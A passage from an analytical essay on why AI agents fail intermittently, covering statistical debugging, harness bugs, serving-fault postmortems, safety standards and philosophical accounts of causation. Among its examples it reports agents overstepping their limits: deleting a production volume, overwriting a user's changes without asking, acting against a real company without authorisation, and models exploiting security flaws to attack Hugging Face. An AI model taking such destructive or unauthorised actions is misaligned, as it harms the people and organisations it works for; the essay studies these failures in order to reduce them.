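*Statistical debugging* looks for the cause of an intermittent failure without reproducing it on demand. Engineers record many conditions during a large number of runs, then look for conditions that are more common in the runs that failed. Ben Liblit and colleagues developed an influential version in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005). For each condition P, they calculate

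$$\text{Increase}(P) = \frac{F(P)}{F(P)+S(P)} - \frac{F_o(P)}{F_o(P)+S_o(P)}$$

Here $F(P)$ and $S(P)$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs in which P was true. $F_o(P)$ and $S_o(P)$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs in which the program reached the point where it checked P, whether or not P was true. The formula measures how much higher the failure rate is when P is true than among all runs that reached that point.

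Suppose a clinic had recorded 1,000 practice sessions on a Therac-25. Operators edited the mode in 100 of them, and in 20 of those they made the edit within eight seconds. Only those 20 sessions failed.

| Condition | Failure rate when checked | Failure rate when true | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator edited the mode | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 18 points |
| Edit took less than 8 seconds | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 points |
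| Error message was number 54 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 points |

The error message appeared in every failed session, but it scores zero because the program selected it after the failure had happened. Subtracting the earlier failure rate removes many such consequences of the failure from the list of possible causes.

A program may contain several faults, and a common one can hide a rarer one. Liblit and colleagues deal with this by choosing the best predictor of failure, setting aside the runs it explains and repeating the analysis on the rest. They used the method to find serious, previously unknown bugs in widely used programs.

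The method can find only conditions that someone has recorded. If the clinic hadn't recorded typing speed, the best clue would have been that the operator edited the mode. That clue would still have helped, because an engineer who edited the mode in every repeat would have been much more likely to see the failure.

A high score also doesn't prove that a condition caused the failure, because some other factor could have produced both, as with Lee's comparison of tool use in successful and failed agent runs. For agents, useful conditions to record include the harness version, the type of server, the time since the last message and whether the harness has shortened the run's record. An engineer can then change the most suspicious condition and compare failure rates.

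### Harness faults that need a particular model response

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies *agent-reactive bugs*, which are failures that need both a particular response from the model and a harness that handles it badly. The harness defect is present in every run but causes a failure only when the model produces a response that triggers it.

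The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, collected 32,373 reports from the public issue trackers of four open-source projects: the command-line agents Codex and Gemini-CLI, and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. They filtered out reports that weren't about bugs, couldn't involve a call to a model or had attracted little discussion. They labeled 255 of the remaining 3,037 reports (8.4%) as agent-reactive.

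In one CrewAI bug, the model sometimes left out the coworker's name when using a tool for asking a coworker a question. The harness then passed an empty value to code that expected text, and the user saw only an obscure Python error. In a Gemini-CLI bug, the model wrote a valid description of a code change, with some of the text between backticks. The harness passed the description to the command line, which treats text between backticks as a command, so that text disappeared from the description.

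These failures look random because nobody can predict when the model will omit a name or use a backtick. But an engineer can send the tool a request with no name and see the error every time, without using a model. Chen and colleagues recommend building tests this way, by saving or imitating the model response that triggered the failure. This small-scale use of record and replay lets an engineer reproduce an intermittent failure at will.

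The most common symptom was a *silent error* (108 bugs), in which the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result. In one Codex case, the harness condensed a long record into a summary that left out the agent's earlier edits. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started. There were also 71 crashes, 34 cases in which an error message replaced the normal output, 33 loops of repeated actions and 9 sessions that froze.

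The researchers also sorted the bugs by what the model had done to trigger them and how the projects' developers had responded:

| What the model did | Bugs | Developers merged a harness fix | Developers blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 | 22 |
| Gave a tool unexpected values | 62 | 22 | 5 |
| Used the wrong message format | 49 | 18 | 5 |
| Took a valid action the harness couldn't handle | 23 | 2 | 0 |
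| Made up a result or event | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Returned an empty response | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Filled up the available context | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Used a tool or argument name that didn't exist | 11 | 5 | 0 |

In the other 154 cases, the developers either took no clear position or didn't reply.

The same model behavior led to different failures in different harnesses, which is good evidence that the harness shaped the failures. Unexpected tool values caused crashes in 11 of 12 LangChain cases. In Gemini-CLI, they most often caused loops (13 of 29 cases), because the harness returned the error to the model, which tried again. In CrewAI, the user usually saw a raw error message.

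The bugs in the table may not all include a harness defect. In the largest group, the model ignored instructions, and developers blamed the model for twice as many of these bugs as they fixed in the harness. In one case, Codex overwrote a user's changes without asking. The user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before editing it, but an OpenAI developer replied that the model had to improve. Such a check would not require predicting what the model will do, although the developer said that OpenAI had tried something similar.

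The 8.4% figure covers only reports with enough discussion, and many users don't notice silent errors, so they never report them. The figure is therefore also not the share of agent failures that these bugs cause.

A new model that omits the coworker's name less often would make the CrewAI failure rarer without fixing the harness, so the failure could become more common again with a later model.

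### Anthropic's three serving faults in 2025

The software that runs a model can also have intermittent faults. In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults.

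| Fault | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | Correct the routing |
| Wrong settings on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips | Out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Undo the change |
| A compiler bug affected how servers picked the likeliest tokens | The best token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Undo the change and use an exact method |

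InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. The wrong settings affected three models for periods of four days to just over a week, and the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

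The compiler bug was a Heisenbug in both Gray's sense and Lindsay's. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers turned on debugging tools.

The routing fault was different because once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong type of server, later ones were likely to go there too. A user could therefore see bad answers all afternoon while an engineer who tried the same prompts saw nothing wrong. Random sampling alone wouldn't make failures cluster by user. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

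A fault like this is hard to detect from overall quality scores. When the routing fault began, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If 5% of answers were normally bad, and 15% of those from the wrong servers were bad, the overall rate would rise only to 5.08%. To detect that rise reliably, an engineer would need about 1.2 million answers from before the fault and as many from after it, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two failure rates. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 140 answers from each, but the engineer would first have to know that server type was worth comparing.

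Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests, run in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, criticized the company for relying on quality tests when it seemed to have no unit tests, which check one small piece of code on its own. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because an engineer can give the token-picking code a list of scores and check that it keeps the highest, without judging whether any answer is good. But the test would have to cover many batch sizes and settings, because the bug appeared only in some of them.

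### A fault that appeared after an hour's break

Claude Code had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced a month of complaints to three changes in the product. Willison (2026) pointed out that the models themselves were not the cause.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the record so that the reasons for each action stay available to it. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness kept removing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model continued working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools.

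An engineer who copied a user's prompt into a new session wouldn't have seen this bug, because the session also had to sit unused for an hour. Nobody thought to report the length of the break, just as nobody thought to report typing speed on the Therac-25. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

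Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. The bug had passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. When the company later asked Claude Opus 4.7 to review the original code changes, with access to the related code, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. As at Yakima, reading the code could reveal a fault that was hard to trigger.

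The other two changes were deliberate but turned out badly. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users wouldn't wait as long. In April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, after weeks of testing had shown no problem. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one. One test showed that the instruction lowered scores by 3%, so they deleted it.

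In all three cases, the model's apparently erratic behavior had a specific cause that Anthropic could remove without retraining. Not every agent failure will have such a cause. The agent in the earlier example would still have a 2% chance of choosing to delete a volume even if the harness and serving software had no bugs. Whether such a probability counts as a fault is a separate question.

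## Whether this is a new kind of failure or a familiar one that is harder to study

If an agent deletes a volume in 2% of runs, some engineers would treat it as ordinary software whose inputs nobody has fully recorded, and keep looking for the trigger. Others would say the agent tends to cause harm at a certain rate, which they can measure and try to lower, and that there is no defect to find. Some accident researchers would object to both views because they doubt that complex accidents have a single root cause.

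### The case that agents are only harder to study

Nobody seems to have defended this view at length, so this argument for it is a reconstruction. An agent is a computer program, and engineers can in principle record or fix everything that makes its runs differ, including the random seed, the order of floating-point additions, the tool results and the model version. The random draw that led to a deletion is then an input that nobody recorded.

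Conventional software can look as erratic as an agent. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter about an international safety standard, states the usual principle that a program which fails on an input will always fail on that input. The input can still arrive at random times. A payroll program that crashes for anyone who started work on 29 February would crash for about one employee in 1,461, and the crashes would seem random to someone who didn't know the date was the cause. An agent that fails 2% of the time could also be failing consistently on particular inputs, though its inputs are much longer.

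Past cases give some support to the view that these failures are familiar but harder to study, because better records or tools revealed a definite trigger in each. The Therac-25's failures seemed unpredictable until Hager noticed that they depended on typing speed. Claude Code seemed to forget things at random until engineers learned that it happened only after a session had sat unused for an hour. Many people blamed concurrency for the differences in models' answers at temperature zero until Thinking Machines Lab traced them to batch size and eliminated them.

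### The case that there may be no defect to remove

This argument is also partly a reconstruction, although some work on safety standards is consistent with it. The payroll fault is in the function that adds a year to a date, but a model's tendency to delete volumes may have no specific location, because the weights that make deletion a likely next step in one situation also produce everything else the model does.

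TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, compares machine learning with conventional software in safety systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In conventional safety software, engineers add a safeguard for each risk and test each one separately. With machine learning, they may add training examples to reduce one risk, but they can't be sure what effect the examples will have, and the examples can disturb what the model learned about other risks. Training data also replaces much of the written specification, so there may be no statement of correct behavior to judge the model against.

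It's also unclear how likely a bad action has to be before it counts as a defect. The softmax formula gives every token a nonzero probability. In the earlier example, lowering deletion's score from 0 to −10 would only cut its probability from 2% to about one in a million. Some decoders discard the least likely tokens before the draw, but this also removes good choices that are unusual, and it can miss a harmful command that begins with a common token. Most people would call 2% unacceptable but might accept one in a billion. Where to set the threshold is a judgment about risk, which inspecting the model can't settle.

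#### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 is a standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. Its two categories of failure are useful for this question, although the standard wouldn't cover a coding agent working on a car rental database. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the definitions. A *random hardware failure* happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. A *systematic failure* is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing, procedures or documentation can eliminate it.

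Any failure that isn't a random hardware failure counts as systematic, which includes all software failures. According to the standard, engineers can predict the rates of random hardware failures reasonably well but can't accurately quantify systematic ones. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the committee left systematic failures out of its rate calculations and thought a change could fix them permanently. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) describes the omission as deliberate and controversial.

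| | Random hardware failure | Systematic failure | Sampled decision to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A worn or broken part | A mistake in design, manufacture or operation | The model's weights, the text it has read and a random draw |
| Result of recreating the conditions | Failure at an unpredictable time | The same failure | Deletion in about 2% of runs |
| Can engineers measure a rate? | Yes | Not accurately | Yes, for conditions they can recreate |
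| Usual remedy | Replace the part or add a spare | Change the design | Change the model, its instructions or its permissions |

Under the standard's definition, the deletion is a systematic failure because no hardware has broken, but the definition fits badly. According to a note to the definition, engineers can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause. Simulating the cause of this one would produce a deletion in only one run out of 50.

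The deletion also differs from a hardware failure. If two parts fail independently and each fails 2% of the time, both fail together only 0.04% of the time, which is why adding a spare reduces failures. Suppose a company asks a second copy of the same model to approve every deletion. If the 2% comes from one situation in 50 that always misleads the model, both copies will make the same mistake and the failure rate will still be 2%.

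The word "random" may not mean much even for hardware. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, raises the question of whether any failures are truly random. A capacitor that burns out has physical causes too, but engineers usually have no reason to trace them when they can predict how many capacitors will fail and replace them. On this reading, "random" and "systematic" describe whether a failure is better handled by predicting its rate or by finding and fixing its cause, and an agent's sampled decisions need some of both.

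#### How newer standards treat AI

TR 5469 notes that AI models are often deterministic but can seem probabilistic, because they work in environments too complex for anyone to describe completely. It discusses estimating their error rates statistically and setting acceptable failure rates where proof isn't possible, an approach engineers had mainly used for parts that wear out. The estimates hold only if the test conditions resemble real use. The report suggests including rare but very harmful events in tests more often than they really happen.

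Safety engineers normally accept some failures. For a protective function that operates only occasionally, IEC 61508's lowest safety level allows dangerous failures in up to one in ten demands, and its highest level in up to one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that an agent meets the highest level would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

TR 5469 doesn't settle the dispute, though. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that it contains guidance but no requirements, and that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial. Ladkin also argues that TR 5469 describes AI as something that answers queries with predictions, which doesn't fit a controller that issues commands. Ladkin wasn't writing about language models, but agents also issue commands.

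ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a standards document for cars, comes closer to recognizing another kind of failure. It separates AI systems that malfunction from those with "functional insufficiencies", meaning roughly that they work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. Its scope statement lists "output insufficiencies" alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. "Output insufficiency" may be the best existing label for the failure when an agent deletes a volume in 2% of runs with no bug anywhere.

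TR 5469's planned successor, TS 22440, was still a draft in spring 2026. The catalog entry for its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, shows that comments closed on 11 April. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance on using AI inside safety functions and on using conventional technology to keep AI systems safe. Railway's 48-hour delay is an example of the latter.

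### The comparison with human error

People also make mistakes at measurable rates without having a defect that anyone could remove. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and railways have studied such mistakes for decades. One of their methods, HEART, which J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s, starts with a typical error rate for a type of task and raises it for bad conditions:

$$P = P_0 \times [(m_1 - 1)a_1 + 1] \times [(m_2 - 1)a_2 + 1] \times \dots$$

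Here $P_0$ is the typical error rate, each $m$ is the most that one condition can multiply it by, and each $a$ is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how strongly that condition applies. HEART gives a routine, fast, well-practiced task an error rate of 2%. A severe shortage of time can multiply that by 11. If the analyst thinks the shortage is half that bad, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the estimated error rate is 12%. The estimate depends heavily on judgment, so two analysts can easily disagree.

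This approach can prevent accidents without explaining individual slips. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. In seven years of the late nineteenth century, coupling trains by hand killed about 16,000 railroad workers and disabled 170,000. Managers blamed the deaths on worker error until the law banned coupling by hand, and the ban didn't require finding out why each worker had slipped.

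Agents are in one way much easier to study than people, because researchers can put an agent back in nearly the same situation and see how often it makes the same mistake. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 and measured the effect of adding a single notice. Nobody could return the Therac-25 operator in Tyler to the same moment with the same memories.

The comparison also has limits. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that people know how to reason about their coworkers but not about agents, which can pursue a goal in ways no coworker would. Hochstein's example is the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, using previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security. Hochstein expects agents' behavior to become harder to reason about as models improve.

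A company's human staff also differ in their habits, while thousands of agents may share one model, so a new version can change all of their error rates at once. HEART's multipliers come from research on people, who change slowly. A similar table for agents might go out of date within months. It might also not hold across tasks, since Opus 5 always declined to proceed in one of Anthropic's restored situations and almost never declined in another.

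### The case that accidents never had a single root cause

The physician Richard Cook, who studied failures in medicine and other complex systems, writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that it is "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. Complex systems have many layers of defense, so a catastrophe takes several small failures at once, none of which would have been enough alone. In a similar statement quoted on the blog Kitchen Soap (2012), Cook, Erik Hollnagel and two other researchers describe the conditions behind an accident as "each necessary but only jointly sufficient".

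Lorin Hochstein applies this to software in *The problem with a root cause is that it explains too much* (Surfing Complexity, 2024). Every large system contains many weaknesses, such as confusing controls and outdated assumptions. If each were a root cause of an outage, the system would be down all the time. To explain a failure, an investigator therefore also has to explain why the system usually works despite these weaknesses.

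The PocketOS deletion fits this description well, since the agent's decision caused as much damage as it did only because the token was powerful and Railway carried out deletions immediately. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the "real" cause was a random draw or a defect in the model.

Hollnagel also thinks investigators should find out how things usually go right and use that to explain why they occasionally go wrong, according to Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast*. For an agent, this means resampling the successful runs as well as the failed ones, because a good outcome may not be typical. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in the original run, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays.

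These critics disagree on some points. Leveson (2004) accepts that a chain of events can explain an accident well when a physical component has failed, but argues that new technology changes how accidents happen and that investigators need models that include social and organizational factors. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) rejects Hollnagel's account of traditional safety engineering, which she says has little or no resemblance to what engineers have done for at least 70 years.

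#### Explaining accidents without repeating them

Air-crash investigators never repeat the crash. *Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) describes how they test a possible factor by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. Australian investigators did this for a plane that flew into high ground near Lockhart River in 2005. Their diagram has 25 boxes: the crash itself, four individual actions, eight local conditions, nine weaknesses in risk controls and three organizational influences. International agreements also require investigators to report hazards they find that are unrelated to the crash.

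Being unable to reproduce a failure may be a bigger problem for agents than for aviation, because air-crash investigators have other support for their claims about what would have happened. They know how a wing behaves at low speed, and they can test the recovered parts and put other pilots in a simulator. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a language model will do after reading a particular page of text.

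Anthropic's July account of its cybersecurity incidents shows the danger of relying mainly on records, as an air-crash investigator might. The company's investigators did this and had to withdraw part of their explanation after doing reruns.

Cook also goes too far in claiming that a system's weaknesses keep changing, making an identical accident extraordinarily unlikely. The Tyler clinic had two nearly identical overdoses three weeks apart, and the same operator made the same correction both times. Some weaknesses persist, so an engineer who finds one should fix it.

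### Whether there is a fault to remove

The criticism of root causes applies most to investigators who stop at the first convenient cause, a mistake that Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* calls "root cause seduction". The criticism applies less to the more modest definition used so far, a condition whose removal should stop the failure from recurring, because such a condition doesn't have to cause the failure by itself. Under Ladkin's similarly modest definition, a root cause is a necessary factor at which the investigators have decided, for stated reasons, to stop looking further back.

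Under the modest definition, most agent accidents probably have removable causes outside the model, such as Railway's missing delay. Hochstein would add that engineers can't fix every weakness, so they should ask whether fixing this one is worth delaying other work.

A condition that engineers can remove is different from a defect inside the model. When Anthropic added an operator's message prohibiting access, Opus 4.7 took no action against the real company in any of the replays. Engineers could supply the missing message, but its absence wasn't a broken part of the model. Similarly, training an intermediate copy of Mythos 5 on more alignment exercises improved its reasoning score, although nobody had located a defect in its weights.

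Manufacturers have long dealt with failures like this. Ladkin's first example of root cause analysis is a production line where only 80% of items pass inspection and the engineers want 99.9%. They are looking for the causes of the low pass rate, and may never learn why a particular item failed.

In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out when a single bad result deserves its own investigation. He separated the ordinary variation of a stable process from variation with a specific cause. Suppose a provider's agents do a task 1,000 times a day and fail in 2% of runs. The average is 20 failures a day, with a standard deviation of

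$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 4.4$$

Shewhart's usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, or about 7 to 33 failures a day. A day with 30 failures needs no separate explanation, but a day with 45 suggests that something has changed, such as the harness. To bring the average below 20, the provider has to change the whole process. Adding a rule to the prompt after each failure would be a poor way to do this, because each rule responds to one random draw and may make other mistakes more likely.

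Some of an agent's bad decisions may have no defect behind them to remove, but that wouldn't make them a new kind of failure. They would resemble the ordinary variation in a factory's output more than a bug in a payroll program. Engineers could still make them less frequent, since lowering a failure rate doesn't always require finding a defect.

### Whether determinism would restore explanation

People who think agents are only harder to study expect engineers to be able to explain a failure once they can repeat the run exactly. That happened with the Therac-25, but the engineers there could also read the code. An engineer who finds a faulty line can say which other cases will fail. Someone who finds the payroll bug, for example, knows that it affects every employee who started on 29 February and nobody else.

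An exact replay of an agent's run doesn't provide this knowledge. In the earlier example, the decoder deletes the volume if it draws a number above 0.98, and a replay might show that it drew 0.983. This fully explains why this run differed from the others, but it doesn't show which other prompts are dangerous or why the threshold wasn't 1.

Image classifiers show that mistakes can be hard to explain even when engineers can reproduce them. Many classifiers make no random draws, so the same picture gets the same label every time. Yet the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes how tiny changes to a picture, which people generally can't see, can lead a classifier to label it completely differently. It also explains that engineers can trace a decision through conventional code but have much more trouble doing so with a complex model.

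Investigators can also find a cause without reproducing the failure, as AECL did when it found the cause of the Yakima overdose by reading the code. For agents, a bigger obstacle than randomness may be that nobody can read a model's weights the way AECL read its software. If researchers learned to do that, they could explain a failure rate without removing the randomness. Determinism would still help them find faults in the harness, which is code they can already read.

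### Whether one deletion can have a cause

Suppose an access token with too many permissions raises the chance that an agent's run ends in a deletion from almost zero to 2%, and one run does. Saying the token caused the deletion may seem wrong, since 98% of runs with the same token ended without one.

Philosophers have mostly rejected that objection. G. E. M. Anscombe argued in *Causality and Determination* (1971) that a cause doesn't have to make its effect inevitable. One of her examples is a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. Nobody can predict whether the counter will reach the reading that sets off the bomb, but if it does, we know what caused the explosion. Michael Scriven had made a similar point in 1959 about paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Most of them never get it, but syphilis still explains the cases of those who do.

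David Lewis proposed in 1986 that one event causes another if the second happens and would have been much less likely without the first. By this test, the token caused the deletion even if the agent had only a one in 10,000 chance of using it that way.

But raising the probability isn't always the right test. Patrick Suppes, who proposed in 1970 that causes raise the probability of their effects, discussed a counterexample from Deborah Rosen. A golfer's ball hits a branch, which normally spoils a shot, but this time it bounces into the hole. The branch caused the success even though it made success less likely. Similarly, a warning about production data might make deletions rarer overall, but lead one agent to look for a token so that it can check the volume, and then to delete the volume.

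Asking what would have happened without a condition can also lead us to count too many conditions as causes. Ladkin imagines a cyclist who sees smoke near home, hurries there without watching the road and punctures a tire on some nails. Without the smoke there would have been no puncture, but it would be odd to call the smoke its cause. The credential mismatch at PocketOS may have been like the smoke. It perhaps started the search that led to the token, but fixing credential mismatches would be a roundabout way to protect a database.

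#### What failure rates reveal about a single run

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) how much experiments can reveal about one event. Let $p_1$ be the failure rate with a condition and $p_0$ the rate without it, both from runs that differ only in that condition. If a run with the condition failed, the probability $N$ that it would not have failed without the condition lies in this range:

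$$\max\left(0, \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \le N \le \min\left(1, \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of unedited replays, and in 23% of replays where investigators added a notice that access was not permitted. If an unedited replay ended in an attack, the probability that the notice would have prevented it is between about 67%, calculated as (69 − 23)/69, and 100%, ignoring the uncertainty in the measured rates.

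When the condition doesn't change the failure rate, the range can be as wide as 0 to 100%. Suppose the agent asks the user in 72% of runs, checks the volume in 26% and deletes it in 2%. A small change to the prompt makes these 70%, 28% and 2%. A decoder that draws a number between 0 and 1 has to list the options in some order:

| Order of options | Draws that delete, original prompt | Draws that delete, changed prompt |
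|---|---|---|
| Ask, check, delete | 0.98 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 |
| Ask, delete, check | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

With the first order, the change would never have prevented a deletion. With the second, it would have prevented every deletion that happened with the original prompt but caused just as many in other runs. The probabilities are the same in both rows, so whether the wording "caused" a particular deletion depends only on how a programmer ordered a list.

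An engineer who wants fewer deletions can ignore this problem, because the deletion rate is 2% in all four cases. It matters more to someone who wants to assign responsibility for a loss, which Ladkin notes is the main purpose of some accident investigations. A lawyer may want to know whether a particular instruction caused a particular deletion. Even with a perfect recording, the answer might depend on an arbitrary detail of the decoder.

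### Observations that would count against each view

If agents are only harder to study, recording more conditions should split their runs into groups that nearly always fail and groups that nearly never do. Recording the length of the break would have largely done this for the Claude Code bug. The random draw itself doesn't count as a condition, because recording it would separate the runs perfectly without helping anyone predict the next failure. If engineers logged everything else about thousands of runs and still found a 2% failure rate in every group, that would be strong evidence against this view. So far the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.6-luna failed in every repeat of the cleanup-script scenario but in only 12 of 30 repeats of the wiki scenario.

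To weaken the view that there may be no defect, researchers would have to find a small part of a model, or a particular set of training examples, whose removal would nearly eliminate destructive actions in many different situations and leave the model's other abilities intact. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. That result fits the view, but it is only one search. The view would also matter less if most destructive failures came from harness faults, but nobody has measured what share do.

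Critics of root causes would be troubled by many accidents, across different models and environments, in which one condition was enough by itself to cause the failure. The claim that investigators can explain agent accidents without repeating them is easier to test. Two teams could investigate the same incidents, one only reading the records and the other also resampling the runs. Each would predict how much a list of proposed fixes would lower the failure rate, and a third team would measure the results. If the team that only read the records predicted as well as the other, companies could skip many reruns. Anthropic's revised explanation suggests that it would do worse, but that evidence comes from one company's investigation of a few incidents.
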